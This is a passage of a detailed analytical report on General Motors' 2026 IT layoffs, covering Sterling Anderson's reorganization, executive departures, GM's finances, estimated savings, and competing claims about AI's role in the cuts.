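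The Seattle office was not a response to the May layoffs either, since CoStar News' *General Motors adds fuel to Seattle leasing momentum* (2026) reported the lease on 17 April. According to GM's Seattle page, the space will hold "up to a couple hundred employees", about as many as already work in the region. GM could fit in more people by having staff share desks, as they will have to come in only three days a week, but the office is too small to hold replacements for most of the 500 to 600 jobs GM cut.

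The Real Deal's *General Motors looks to popular Silicon Valley city* (2025) reported that GM was considering replacing eight to ten Bay Area properties, totaling more than a million square feet, with a single campus of about 400,000 square feet. The reduction is weak evidence about staffing, since a company can give up half-empty buildings while it hires.

### Competing with technology companies

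GM was competing for these people with Google, Nvidia and Apple, as The Next Web pointed out, and most machine-learning engineers would not look first for a job in Warren. GM offers senior AI engineers in California substantial base pay, plus a bonus that depends on company and individual performance. Its ads also mention discounts on GM vehicles, but not shares. Large technology companies usually pay senior engineers partly in shares, which can be worth as much as the salary.

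GM can offer recruits unusual data and a physical product. Its telemetry job ad describes a constant stream of data from millions of connected vehicles, and an engineer who wants to work on cars or factories has fewer employers to choose from than one who wants to build chatbots. GM has also hired senior staff from technology companies, including its head of digital products and infrastructure, who came from Microsoft.

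Other terms made the search harder. In all five ads in the table, GM refuses to sponsor a work visa, now or in the future. That excludes many foreign graduates of American universities, who make up a large share of people with advanced training in AI. GM would not pay for the AI Agent Engineer to move to Austin or Warren, although it might pay relocation costs for three of the other jobs. GM had employed people in Seattle remotely, without an office there, but GeekWire reported that staff living within 50 miles of its new office, two blocks from Amazon's headquarters, will have to come in three days a week.

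## What did Sterling Anderson change at GM, and which executives left?

GM had been recruiting senior people from technology companies for several years before the IT layoffs. The most powerful of them is Sterling Anderson, who joined in June 2025 as chief product officer, a new position. By mid-December he had taken over vehicle software, and the three executives who had led GM's work on software and AI had left.

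### Anderson's career, job and pay

Anderson trained as a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he developed a safety system that shared control of a car with the driver. At Tesla he led the program for the Model X, an electric SUV, and then the team that delivered Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. In 2017 he co-founded Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks. GM (2025) announced his appointment on 12 May 2025, almost exactly a year before the IT layoffs. Aurora had recently begun running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston.

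Anderson reports to Mark Reuss, GM's president. He is responsible for gas and electric vehicles throughout their life, including hardware, software, connected services and user experience. He is the first outsider GM has hired to lead product development since Bob Lutz in 2001, according to CBT News' *GM taps former Tesla Autopilot lead Sterling Anderson as chief product officer*. Reuss said he wanted to integrate software and hardware more tightly and shorten development cycles. WardsAuto reported that Anderson divides his time between Warren and Mountain View, and that he led more than 20,000 employees by late 2025.

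In its 2026 proxy statement, the document that a company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, GM (2026) gave Anderson's target pay for 2025 as $16 million. Reuss's target was $17.5 million, and that of Paul Jacobson, the chief financial officer, was $13 million. Only $1 million of Anderson's target was salary, and most of the rest was stock. GM also gave him one-time awards worth $24 million:

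- $3 million in cash, which he earned in December 2025 for his first six months' work;
- $10 million in stock, half of it due in July 2026 and half in July 2027, if he stays;
- $11 million in stock, due in February 2027, if he stays and GM meets targets for cash flow and profit margin.

The board's compensation committee said it had to offer this much to draw Anderson away from Aurora, where he had a significant stake. Kalea Hall reported in April 2026 that he received $16 million for 2025, but GM's figure is a target. Adding the $16 million to the $24 million in one-time awards to get $40 million would probably count some of the money twice, because GM said it designed the awards to give him a chance to reach his target pay. In December 2026, $16 million of the $24 million, at its original value, still depended on his staying at GM.

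### How GM joined cars and software

Dave Richardson and Baris Cetinok had run GM's software and services organization since June 2024. Richardson managed the engineers who wrote the code, and Cetinok ran product management, deciding what the software should do and when to release it. When GM promoted them, chief executive Mary Barra said their leadership had made GM's path to a "tech-forward future" clearer, according to Corp! Magazine's *Cetinok, Richardson to Lead GM's Software and Services Organization*.

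In March 2025 GM hired Barak Turovsky, who had led AI work at Cisco and Google, as its first chief AI officer. His job was to promote AI in vehicles and elsewhere in the business, and he reported to Richardson, according to The Star's *GM hires chief AI officer for new role* (2025). That August, Richardson was still assembling an AI organization under Turovsky and John Anderson, a former Google scientist who led AI research. Axios' *GM's AI vision* (2025) described the organization's purpose as the practical one of making cars safer and better and factories more efficient.

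When Sterling Anderson joined GM, he became responsible on paper for the software in its vehicles, but Richardson still managed the people who wrote it. To add automatic parking to a car, for example, GM would have needed Anderson's hardware engineers to fit the sensors, Richardson's programmers to write the code, and Cetinok's managers to decide how the feature should behave. If the three groups disagreed about cost or timing, a more senior executive would have had to settle it.

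At the end of October 2025, GM combined vehicle software engineering and its Global Product organization under Anderson. In the TechCrunch report *GM tech executive shakeup continues on software team*, Korosec (2025) described the plan as replacing separate teams that had overlapping roles with a single organization for hardware, software, AI and product. By late November, Anderson led vehicle and manufacturing engineering, batteries, and product management for software and services.

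### Three departures in six weeks

| Executive | Job at GM | Joined GM | Left GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave Richardson | Senior vice president, software and services engineering | September 2023 | 31 October 2025 |
| Barak Turovsky | Chief AI officer | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Baris Cetinok | Senior vice president, software and services product management | September 2023 | 12 December 2025 |

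GM said Richardson had chosen to step down and that the parting was amicable. Nine days earlier, he had appeared on stage in New York with Barra and Reuss to present the company's software plans. GM gave vehicle software engineering to Anderson at about the time Richardson left, so Richardson would have lost much of his job even if he had wanted to stay.

The connection is clearer in Cetinok's case. GM told WardsAuto that it was integrating product management with engineering, now that Global Product contained both hardware and software engineers. With those two groups under one executive, GM had less need for a separate head of software products.

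Turovsky announced his exit on LinkedIn, just over eight months after GM announced his hiring. He said he would take a sabbatical to work on "some exciting new ideas". GM would not say whether it planned to replace him. According to CIO Dive, GM pointed to its plan to spread AI work across the company, under which his team moved to manufacturing engineering. That group had obvious uses for AI, since GM was already using it to simulate production lines, inspect welds and find possible leaks in battery packs. It is a less obvious place for people working on AI in the cars themselves.

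It is not entirely clear whose organization the AI team joined. In June 2025, GM put manufacturing engineering under Mike Trevorrow, the head of global manufacturing, who reported to Reuss (GM, 2025). But that November, Korosec listed manufacturing engineering among Anderson's teams. Unless Korosec was using the term loosely, GM had moved the group by then, and the AI specialists ended up under Anderson.

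Turovsky's exit is weak evidence of how highly GM valued AI, because chief AI officer was still a new job at most companies. In an IBM survey from early 2025, just over a quarter of organizations had one, up from 11% in 2023. Martha Heller, who runs a search firm for technology executives, told CIO Dive that she expected many more abrupt changes while companies worked out what the job was.

David Whiston, an analyst at Morningstar, said he just wanted one of GM's Silicon Valley recruits to last longer than six to nine months, according to CleanTechnica's *GM Might Be Preparing For A Big Tech Transition* (2025). Turovsky's stay was that short, and Mike Abbott led GM's software for only about ten months, but Richardson and Cetinok each stayed for more than two years. Even so, GM had changed the leadership of its software three times in under three years, less time than it takes to develop a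 new vehicle platform.

Gil Golan's exit as GM's chief technology officer was unrelated to the 2025 reorganization. He left after one month, effective 1 November, according to an undated report by Steve LeVine for The Information. The year was most likely 2023, well before Anderson joined. A week before news of his departure, Golan had described a plan to hire a "dream team" of battery scientists and have GM make batteries from the ground up.

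### Who arrived

GM hired Behrad Toghi from Apple as its AI lead in October 2025, the month before Turovsky, its chief AI officer, left. It also hired Rashed Haq as vice president of autonomous vehicles. He had led AI and robotics for five years at Cruise, the self-driving taxi company that GM had owned and closed.

Cristian Mori, who had worked at Boston Dynamics and the electric carmaker Rivian, became head of robotics in Anderson's organization. GM's manufacturing engineers already developed robots and automation but had never had a chief of robotics. In November Ed Nightingale, a former vice president of Microsoft Research, became vice president of digital products and infrastructure. WardsAuto described that job as leading engineering teams that deliver new software on a high-performance computing platform.

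Toghi, Haq and Mori have narrower jobs than the people they followed. Richardson and Cetinok had together run a whole software organization, while Haq's field is self-driving and Mori's is robots. This left Anderson as the only executive responsible for coordinating their work.

### The cars GM wants to build

GM's plans for self-driving changed in 2024, when it closed Cruise. GM had bought the company in 2016 and invested billions of dollars in it, but shut it down after a high-profile accident (Alaniz, *GM Is Quietly Looking For Its Next CEO*). In 2021, GM had projected that Cruise would bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, about a sixth of the total revenue GM hoped for (Muller, 2026, *GM's Mary Barra is "not going anywhere"*). GM now wants to sell self-driving as a feature of cars that people own.

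GM's Super Cruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road. It had more than 620,000 subscribers at the end of 2025, nearly 80% more than a year earlier. In 2028, GM plans to introduce an "eyes-off" version, first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an electric SUV. This version is much harder to build because the car has to detect hazards such as a stopped truck and respond safely by itself, without relying on an attentive driver to brake if it fails.

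GM also plans to introduce a central vehicle computer in 2028, in both gas and electric models. A conventional car has dozens of small computers, such as one for the brakes and another for the screen, often running software from different suppliers. GM wants to run the main systems, including powertrain, steering, safety and entertainment, on a single fast processor. It said the new design would have ten times the capacity for over-the-air software updates and 35 times the AI performance. The Next Web reported that GM had contracted with Nvidia for the processor, Drive Thor, which will replace a Qualcomm system.

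A shared computer is a good reason to put one executive in charge of both hardware and software. Engineers have to choose the processor years before the car goes on sale. If programmers discover late that the driving software needs more computing power than the chip has left, GM must either drop a feature or redesign the hardware. Someone in charge of both groups can make that trade-off early. But GM could have achieved much the same by getting two executives to cooperate, and a single organization of more than 20,000 people has coordination problems of its own.

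GM gets some of the AI in its cars from other companies. In spring 2026 it announced that it would replace Google Assistant with Google's Gemini in about 4 million US vehicles from the 2022 model year onward, according to S&P Global's *General Motors to update model year 2022 and newer vehicles in US* (2026). GM could reach that many cars quickly because those vehicles already had Google's software built in. GM also planned to launch its own assistant later in 2026, using a model that it would adapt with data about its vehicles. S&P Global noted that OnStar, GM's connected-car service, would help shape the assistant.

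### What Anderson asks of engineers

Anderson and Kurt Kelty, another Tesla veteran who runs GM's battery work, have been promoting a "no sacred cows" culture, as Lichtenberg (2026) calls it in the Fortune article *'I want to see red'*. GM wants engineers to fail fast and "speak fearlessly". The title appears to refer to the colors used in project reports, where green means on schedule and red means trouble. On this view, an engineer whose reports are always green has set targets that are too easy.

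The approach makes sense for battery development, where a team may have to ruin many cells to find a process that works. Discovering that a coating cracks is cheaper in a laboratory than after equipping a factory. The approach suits braking software or a payroll system less well, since a failure that reaches users can injure someone or leave thousands of people unpaid. Lichtenberg's examples come from the battery teams in Warren, so they do not show how far the culture has spread or whether it reached the IT department.

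According to CBT News, employees in GM's self-driving programs welcomed Anderson, but others questioned the return of former Cruise leaders and his defense of GM's system for ranking employees' performance. A ranking system can discourage the openness GM says it wants, because employees are less likely to report bad news if they think it will count against them. There is no public evidence that GM used the rankings to decide whom to lay off from IT.

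### A contender to succeed Barra

GM hired Anderson with the understanding that he would have a good chance of succeeding Barra as CEO if he brought advanced software and self-driving technology to its vehicles, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *GM's Barra Tests Anderson for CEO Job With Car-Tech Mission* (2025).

In November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that GM was working with a search firm to find possible successors to Barra and was considering both internal and outside candidates. The internal candidates were Anderson, Reuss and Jacobson, according to Alaniz's account of the report. TMTPost's *通用汽车据悉物色CEO潜在继任者，对内外部人选均持开放态度* cites a person who knew the board's thinking as saying that Barra might stay for another year, as chief executive or executive chair, to ease the handover. A few days later Bloomberg named Anderson the favorite, according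 to Dobler's (2026) *Laut Bloomberg ist Ex-Tesla-Manager Anderson Favorit für die GM-Spitze*.

Barra, who turns 65 in December 2026, played this down. "Will I retire someday? Sure, but not now," she told Muller. She described the search as good governance and declined to say whether she had given the board a date. The reports about candidates all rely on unnamed sources, and the board probably hasn't decided, since it is still looking outside the company. The reports are good evidence that Anderson is a serious contender, but weaker evidence that he is ahead of the other two.

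### Did his reorganization cause the IT cuts?

GM has not connected the IT layoffs to its plan for new vehicles. Its statement on the layoffs was about the IT organization and did not mention Anderson or vehicles. Bloomberg reported that the layoffs had two aims, lower costs and different skills, and neither required a change in who ran vehicle software. The Next Web's article on the layoffs makes them look like part of the vehicle plan because it also describes the Nvidia contract and the hiring of Toghi and Haq.

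GM has not said publicly whether IT reported to Anderson in May 2026. If it did, he must at least have approved the cuts. GM had put IT and vehicle software together under Abbott in 2023, and Richardson may have inherited both. GM's explanation of the October 2025 reorganization makes this a little more likely. It said the aim was to deliver technology faster to "our customers and the company", and technology for the company sounds like IT.

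But IT was probably outside Anderson's organization. GM said only that *vehicle* software engineering was joining it, and if Richardson had also been in charge of IT, GM may have moved IT elsewhere. In the proxy statement it began mailing to shareholders on 20 April 2026, three weeks before the layoffs, GM described Anderson's responsibilities as significant and listed vehicles, hardware, software, services and user experience, but not internal systems. GM was justifying $24 million in special awards at the time, so it had good reason to mention a department of several thousand people if he ran one.

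Nightingale is another possible head of IT, because "digital products and infrastructure" could include a company's internal systems, though it could equally mean the computing that GM's engineers use to develop cars. WardsAuto's description of the job fits either reading and does not name his manager.

The order of events also makes it less likely that Anderson was the main cause. GM announced the closure of its Chandler IT operation two years before he arrived, and it laid off software staff in August 2024. It began closing the Roswell center in the same week that Richardson left. Closing an office takes months to plan, so GM had almost certainly decided to close Roswell before it gave Anderson control of vehicle software. He may still have added to the pressure for further cuts.

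An indirect link is more plausible. Some IT work, such as building simulation tools or managing data from cars, is close to vehicle engineering. After Anderson combined the vehicle teams, GM may have found that an IT team was maintaining much the same system as one of his teams, and closed the IT version. That would fit the Detroit Free Press's report that GM wanted to reduce overlap, and the recent restructuring of their units that the dismissed data analyst and data scientist described to CNBC. But the retirement of Alan Wexler, the strategy chief to whom GM's enterprise data teams reported, could instead have prompted that restructuring. He retired in the same month that Anderson took over vehicle software. Overlap with the vehicle teams also would not explain cuts among people who ran personnel or accounting systems, if GM made any.

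GM may also have cut IT jobs partly to free up money for engineers who work on cars. In that case, Anderson's plans would have increased the need for money, while another executive decided where to find it. Part of Anderson's pay depends on cash flow and profit margin, but GM used the same measures for its other top executives in 2024, so his pay does not suggest that he had a special motive to cut IT.

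The reorganization explains the departures of Richardson and Cetinok well, Turovsky's fairly well, and the IT layoffs much less well. Articles that present the layoffs as Anderson's decision go beyond the evidence. The reorganization and the layoffs may both stem from a belief Barra has expressed. She told Muller that she regretted not recruiting experienced software engineers more aggressively, after GM had at first relied on employees with expertise in other areas. She was talking about GM's missed targets, not the IT department, but the same belief could have led her to approve Anderson's hiring in 2025 and, separately, the replacement of IT staff in 2026.

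## Were the cuts meant to save money?

News outlets disagreed about whether GM cut IT jobs to save money. Bloomberg and CNBC described lower costs as one of the aims. The Next Web wrote that GM "is not reducing headcount for cost savings" and was only exchanging one set of skills for another.

GM has not publicly confirmed either account, and its statement on the layoffs did not mention money. Bloomberg spoke to people who knew about the cuts, but did not explicitly attribute the part about costs to them. The Next Web named no source for its claim, and the same article later describes GM and Meta as "spending the savings on AI infrastructure". It mainly argues that GM was healthy enough to afford rebuilding its technology staff, which is true, but a healthy company can still want to spend less.

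Layoffs can also save money and change a company's mix of skills at the same time. A company that dismisses six people and hires one AI engineer does both. GM's earlier layoffs, its finances and the likely size of the saving help show how much cost mattered.

### Five rounds of salaried layoffs

GM made at least five rounds of salaried layoffs between August 2024 and May 2026, and gave a different reason each time.

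| Date | Jobs cut | Group | GM's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | about 1,000 | Software and services | Simplifying the organization to move faster |
| November 2024 | about 1,000 | Mostly salaried staff, in several departments | Efficiency, team structure and priorities |
| October 2025 | more than 200 | Computer-aided design engineers in Warren | Restructuring design engineering |
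| October 2025 | 325 | IT and support staff in Roswell | Bringing technical teams together in hubs |
| May 2026 | about 500 to 600 | IT department | "Transforming" the department |

GM is not known to have made another salaried cut on this scale between May and early December 2026.

GM came closest to giving cost as a reason in November 2024, when it spoke of efficiency. The other explanations may well be true, and closing Roswell did concentrate GM's IT staff in fewer places. But if GM had only wanted to simplify, restructure or relocate its teams, it could have hired about as many people as it dismissed, and it did not do that.

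At the end of 2023 GM had about 76,000 salaried employees. Two years later it had about 68,000, according to General Motors' *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US securities regulators for 2025. That is a fall of more than 10%. The company's total workforce fell by about the same number, from roughly 163,000 to 155,000, so GM had almost as many hourly workers at the end of the period as at the start. (The Next Web was still using the older total in May 2026.)

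The four rounds of layoffs before 2026 account for only about 2,500 of the 8,000 salaried jobs that disappeared. GM also wound down Cruise's robotaxi business in 2025, which probably explains much of the rest. Some people will have resigned or retired without GM replacing them. The decline therefore doesn't prove that GM had a single plan to shrink its office staff. But it fits Bloomberg's account better than The Next Web's, because a company that was only replacing workers with others who had different skills would have kept its headcount roughly level.

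GM's filings also support the cost explanation. In its annual report, the company said it continued to "prioritize driving down costs to improve profitability". In its first-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), GM said in a passage on how Barra reviews the business that it was focusing on an efficient fixed cost structure and "managing overall global headcount".

Fixed costs stay much the same however many vehicles a company sells. If GM builds 10% fewer pickups, it buys less steel but still needs the same payroll system and the people who maintain it. Salaried staff are therefore an obvious place to cut fixed costs. But the passage applies to the whole company and sets no target for the IT department. "Managing" headcount could also mean holding it steady.

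### Was GM short of money?

GM was making plenty of money when it cut the IT jobs. Its adjusted profit, the measure it prefers, was $12.7 billion in 2025. This is profit before interest, tax and special charges, which are costs such as factory write-downs that a company reports separately from its ordinary operating results. GM's net income, after all of these, was only $2.7 billion, including a net loss of $3.3 billion in the fourth quarter. AutoInformed's *GM Posts 2025 Net of $12.7B on $185B Revenue* labels the adjusted profit as net income in its headline, but the article has both figures right.

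In the first quarter of 2026, the last before the layoffs, General Motors had revenue of $43.6 billion and net income of $2.6 billion. Net income was down slightly from $2.8 billion a year earlier, but adjusted profit rose 22%, to $4.3 billion.

Much of that increase came from an expected tariff refund. After the US Supreme Court ruled against some of the tariffs that GM paid in 2025, GM added about $500 million to its first-quarter profit. The Washington Examiner's *GM bests Wall Street expectations with incoming $500 million tariff refund* (2026) noted that GM had not yet received the money. Without the refund, adjusted profit would have risen by about 7.5%.

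In *Q1 2026 Letter to Shareholders*, Barra (2026) raised the forecast for the year's adjusted profit by $500 million, to between $13.5 billion and $15.5 billion. The increase matched the refund, so GM was no more optimistic about its underlying business than it had been in January. Other costs were rising. Bloomberg's *GM Warns ‘Across the Board’ Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026) reported that GM now expected commodity inflation to reduce its adjusted profit by as much as $2 billion in 2026, up from a previous maximum of $1.5 billion. Paul Jacobson, the chief financial officer, mentioned aluminum, steel, transportation and logistics. GM still expected to pay $2.5 billion to $3.5 billion in tariffs over the year, $500 million less than its original estimate, according to Used Car News' *GM Reports Q1 Financials, Dividend* (2026).

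GM published those results on 28 April, thirteen days before it began the IT layoffs, so rising costs were on executives' minds at the time. Those costs are unlikely to have started the planning, though, because choosing 500 to 600 people in several countries and preparing their severance takes longer than two weeks.

GM's results improved after the layoffs. In July, *Q2 2026 Letter to Shareholders* (Barra, 2026) raised the company's forecast again and reported an adjusted profit margin of 8.6% in North America, 2.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier. The letter lists greater operating efficiency among the company's improvements but does not mention the IT layoffs.

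General Motors' *GM releases 2026 third-quarter results and updates full-year 2026 guidance* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $50.0 billion and net income of $3.3 billion. Adjusted profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $4.1 billion, and GM narrowed its full-year forecast to between $14.5 billion and $15.5 billion, according to AlphaSense's *General Motors Co Earnings* (2026). KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures* reported that GM's shares fell the day the results came out because the company warned of higher commodity costs and lower truck sales in the coming months.

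### Electric vehicles and the factory layoffs

GM's retreat from electric vehicles (EVs) reduced its reported profit more than anything else. GM had built factories and signed supply contracts for far more EVs than it could sell once the federal government ended tax credits for buyers and began to relax emissions rules. It then had to write down equipment and compensate suppliers. News reports give different totals for these special charges, mostly because they cover different periods and items.

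| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $6.0 billion | EV charges in the fourth quarter of 2025 |
| $7.1 billion | All special charges GM announced for that quarter, including $1.1 billion unrelated to EVs |
| $7.6 billion | EV charges in the third and fourth quarters of 2025 |
| $7.9 billion | GM's own total for 2025, from its annual report |
| $11.2 billion | EV charges from mid-2025 to September 2026 |

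The $7.1 billion figure is the easiest to misread because it includes $1.1 billion that the trade publication ESG Dive linked to the restructuring of GM's joint venture in China. The $7.6 billion figure comes from Bloomberg's *GM’s EV Charges Balloon to $7.6 Billion as US Demand Craters* (2026), published before GM had closed its books for the year. The best figure for 2025 is the $7.9 billion in the annual report.

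The $11.2 billion comes from La Télé's *General Motors relève ses prévisions après un troisième trimestre meilleur que prévu* (2026), which reported that GM expected about $1 billion more in the fourth quarter. Subtracting the 2025 charges leaves roughly $3.3 billion to $3.6 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

Some of these charges only reduce the value of assets in GM's accounts, but the company classed $4.7 billion of the 2025 total as costs it would have to pay in cash. It paid out $2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026. GM could not spend that money on new vehicles, engineers or its own shares, so the EV retreat may have increased the pressure to save elsewhere.

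The retreat also led to much larger layoffs in GM's factories. The Next Web reported that GM had laid off 1,750 workers indefinitely and another 1,670 temporarily at EV and battery plants. About 1,200 of the indefinite layoffs were at Factory Zero, the Detroit plant that builds GM's large electric pickups and SUVs. In April 2026 GM suspended development of their next generation, which leaves the plant with less future work.

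Weak demand explains far more of the indefinite layoffs at Factory Zero than the roughly 50 robots GM has installed there, because a plant that builds fewer trucks needs fewer workers with or without new robots. Even if each robot did the work of five people, the 50 would account for only 250 jobs, about a fifth of those layoffs.

Unlike the factory layoffs, the IT layoffs have no direct link to EV demand. A dealer's ordering system or a payroll program needs about the same maintenance whether GM sells electric pickups or gas ones. The factory layoffs also affected mostly hourly workers and the IT layoffs mostly salaried staff, so adding them together would misrepresent what GM did in May.

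### Why a profitable company still cuts jobs

Managers have reason to cut a job they think GM no longer needs even when profits are high. If two IT teams maintain similar systems, merging them saves as much in a good year as in a bad one. Reducing overlap, which the Detroit Free Press reported as one of the aims, would lower costs even if GM's main purpose was to organize the department better. A good year is also a convenient time for layoffs because the company can easily afford the severance.

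GM had also told investors in its annual report that its top priority was returning to an adjusted margin of 8% to 10% in North America "as quickly as possible." Managers may come under pressure to meet that target by cutting jobs, even when most of the increase in costs has come from elsewhere. GM can decide how many people it employs, but it can't control tariffs or the price of steel, and raising its own prices could lose it customers.

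Carmakers also have reason to be cautious because sales can fall quickly in a recession while fixed costs don't. In a 2026 presentation, Jacobson showed that GM's car business generated an average of about $10 billion a year in cash after investment from 2022 to 2025, up from about $3 billion a year from 2015 to 2021. He argued that the extra cash made GM more resilient through the economic cycle and allowed it to invest in people, products and technologies. By that reasoning, GM should control its payroll while business is good instead of waiting for a downturn to force larger cuts.

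GM's spending on its own shares makes it hard to argue that the company *needed* to cut the jobs. According to AlphaSense, by October 2026 GM had spent $6.3 billion that year on buybacks, which return cash to investors, and its board had approved up to $20 billion more over several years. GM could have kept the whole IT staff by spending slightly less on shares. Its executives presumably thought the jobs were no longer worth what they cost.

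Savings from GM's earlier layoffs are hard to find in its published accounts. In the first quarter of 2026, the selling, general and administrative expenses of its automotive business were $2.07 billion, about 4% higher than a year earlier, even though GM had fewer salaried employees. The layoffs may still have saved money, because these expenses include advertising and many other costs besides office salaries.

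### How much could GM save?

GM has not published its average cost per IT employee or an estimate of the savings from the IT layoffs, but the savings can be roughly calculated with a few assumptions.

The savings depend first on how much GM spent on each employee it dismissed. GM's job ads offered data engineers in Austin and Warren base pay of about $125,000 to $174,000. The dismissed employees varied widely in seniority, and some worked in other countries, where pay may be lower, so $90,000 to $165,000 seems a reasonable estimate of their average base pay. Bonuses, health insurance, retirement contributions and payroll taxes might add somewhat more than a third, bringing the total cost to $125,000 to $225,000 per employee per year. If GM cut 600 jobs, it would save $75 million to $135 million a year, before subtracting the cost of new hires.

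New AI and data specialists would probably cost more than the people they replaced, so the second assumption is a full cost of $175,000 to $300,000 per specialist. The table shows how the annual saving changes with the number of specialists GM hires. The low estimate uses the lower cost for both groups, and the high estimate uses the higher cost.

| Replacements hired | Low estimate | High estimate |
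|---|---|---|
| none | $75 million saved | $135 million saved |
| 80 | $61 million saved | $111 million saved |
| 300 | $23 million saved | $45 million saved |
| 600 | $30 million extra cost | $45 million extra cost |

The second row is the most useful because it matches the roughly 80 IT vacancies at the time of the layoffs, but the actual number of replacements could be higher or lower.

GM also had to pay severance, which it would normally record in the quarter when it notified the workers. If the average person received four months' base pay and $4,000 toward health care, the total would be about $20 million to $35 million. With 80 replacements, GM would recover that in about four months. It would save about $41 million to $76 million in the first year and $61 million to $111 million in each later year.

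The annual saving is 0.4% to 0.7% of the adjusted profit of around $15 billion that GM expects in 2026. It is also much smaller than the $500 million that GM added to its forecast of commodity inflation in April. The IT layoffs could not have made a noticeable difference to GM's results for the year, so GM is unlikely to have made them to rescue its profit forecast.

At the same cost per employee, the larger decline of 8,000 salaried staff would save GM $1.0 billion to $1.8 billion a year, or about 7% to 12% of its adjusted profit. The real figure may be lower, because some of those people worked at Cruise or in countries with lower pay. Still, a series of cuts that are each trivial relative to profits can add up to substantial savings, which is a good reason to take cost seriously as a motive for the May layoffs, despite the small sum involved.

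The estimates also provide a test of The Next Web's claim. With the costs paired as in the table, GM would break even if it hired about 430 to 450 replacements. If the dismissed employees' costs were at the bottom of the assumed range and the new specialists' costs at the top, the break-even number would fall to 250, still about three times the number of IT vacancies in May.

The calculation leaves out several costs that are hard to estimate, including recruiters' fees, new AI tools and any work that GM hands to contractors. It also leaves out the cost of mistakes by people who do not yet know GM's systems. An error that stopped a large truck plant for a few days could use up much of a year's savings. But these costs matter more for whether GM saves money than for whether it meant to.

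Saving money was therefore probably one of GM's aims, as Bloomberg reported, but the evidence is too indirect to show whether it mattered more than changing the IT department's mix of skills. GM could settle the question by publishing how many people it has hired into the department since May and how many work there now.

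## Had AI taken over the work?

GM cut 500 to 600 IT jobs while advertising only about 80, so it had to reassign or end most of the dismissed employees' work. It could have given the work to AI, the remaining staff or contractors, or ended some of it, for example by retiring an old system. GM has not said what it did, and it declined to discuss AI's role in the layoffs with CNBC.

Much of the coverage connected the layoffs with AI anyway, but the connection took at least three forms, and each needs different evidence.

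### Three claims about AI

The strongest claim is that AI now does the work of the people GM laid off. For example, an AI agent might answer questions that employees used to ask the help desk, leaving its staff with little to do. To establish this, GM would have to show which tasks AI had taken over, when, and how often a person still had to step in. Records of support requests would be good evidence. If AI agents had resolved none of the requests in early 2025 and most of them by April 2026, and GM had then halved the help desk, the link between AI and those layoffs would be hard to dispute.

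A more modest claim is that AI doesn't do anyone's whole job but makes staff productive enough that GM needs fewer of them. For example, eight programmers with good AI tools can do what ten did before. To test this, one could compare how much similar teams produced before and after they adopted AI, and check that errors did not rise. If GM cut a tenth of the department, each remaining employee would have to do only about 11% more to maintain the same output. AI tools could plausibly achieve that for programmers, but so could merging a few duplicate systems.

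GM may also have simply wanted people with different skills, such as engineers who can build AI agents. This could be true even if AI had taken over none of the dismissed employees' work. Job ads and the qualifications of the people GM dismissed and hired could help test this explanation.

The word "replace" makes these claims easy to confuse. The National CIO Review's *New AI-Native Talent Is Replacing Legacy IT Roles at GM* describes people with new skills taking over from people with old ones. But the OECD's *Detroit Automakers Cut 20,000 White-Collar Jobs Due to AI-Driven Automation* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, says technologies "are replacing traditional roles" at GM, Ford and Stellantis. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, warns that such entries do not represent its official views.

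CNBC reported the same total more carefully. Its headline, *Detroit automakers have cut over 20,000 U.S. salaried jobs as AI looms*, mentions AI but does not give it as the cause. The article attributes notable cuts at GM before the IT layoffs to Cruise's closure and regular workforce reviews.

### What people at GM said

An unnamed person at GM who spoke to CNBC is the only insider known to have linked the layoffs to AI. The person said AI played a role, as GM was continuing to hire people with AI skills, but was not the only reason. That supports the claim about skills. CNBC did not report the person saying that AI had taken over anyone's tasks or that GM had measured a gain in productivity. CNBC paraphrased the remark, so the exact words are unknown and may have been broader than the published version.

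Bloomberg likewise described an effort to bring in staff with skills "in other technology areas". Barra had made a similar argument in January about turnover among GM's top executives, saying that the people who got a company to "point A" are not always the ones who will get it to "point B". Her remark reflects how she thinks about staffing in general but doesn't explain why GM dismissed anyone from IT.

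The dismissed data scientist gave CNBC the best evidence for the claim about productivity. "They're going to push AI for everyday work and everything else," this person said, adding from experience that AI can make a programmer much more productive. Someone who has just lost a job at GM has little reason to exaggerate the benefits of the company's tools. But the data scientist did not say how much time AI had saved their team, or whether managers had used any savings to decide how many people to keep.

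This person also said that AI is of little use to someone who does not know the business, which is a good argument against the idea that AI could do the whole job. Suppose warranty costs have doubled at one factory because GM moved a troublesome car there in March, and a manager wants to know why. An AI model could write the database query, but it might miss the cause unless someone mentioned the move or it was in the records. The argument is weaker against the idea that AI could reduce the number of staff, because GM could give one experienced analyst AI tools and dismiss another.

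GM had also encouraged both former employees to use AI more. The trade publication American Machinist inferred from this that GM would rely more widely on AI for data work after the layoffs. GM may well do so, but the encouragement is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts. Many companies urge staff to use AI without laying them off, and a company that had already automated a team's work would have less reason to train that team.

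### Where the 90% figure comes from

The most widely quoted number about AI at GM comes from Barra's opening remarks on the company's earnings call of 28 April 2026. According to the transcript *General Motors Co ($GM) Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), she said that AI now generates "nearly 90%" of the autonomy team's code. That team is developing the eyes-off version of Super Cruise, and she said the way GM was building it reflected how seriously the company was embracing AI "across the enterprise". Her same-day letter to shareholders does not include the figure.

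Barra was talking about the code the team writes now, but some reports treated her figure as a share of all the product's code. Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* (2026) quotes her correctly in the text but misstates her claim in the headline. The Next Web wrote that AI had written nearly 90% of the code for GM's self-driving software. The two shares can be very different. If the team already had a million lines of human-written code and added 100,000 more, 90,000 of them from AI, AI would have written only about 8% of the total.

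Barra did not explain how GM had counted. "Generated by AI" could cover a whole program that an agent wrote from a short description, or a line that a coding tool suggested and an engineer accepted. The count might include code that engineers later rewrote. It might also include automated tests and simulation tools, which can be long and repetitive but never run in a car.

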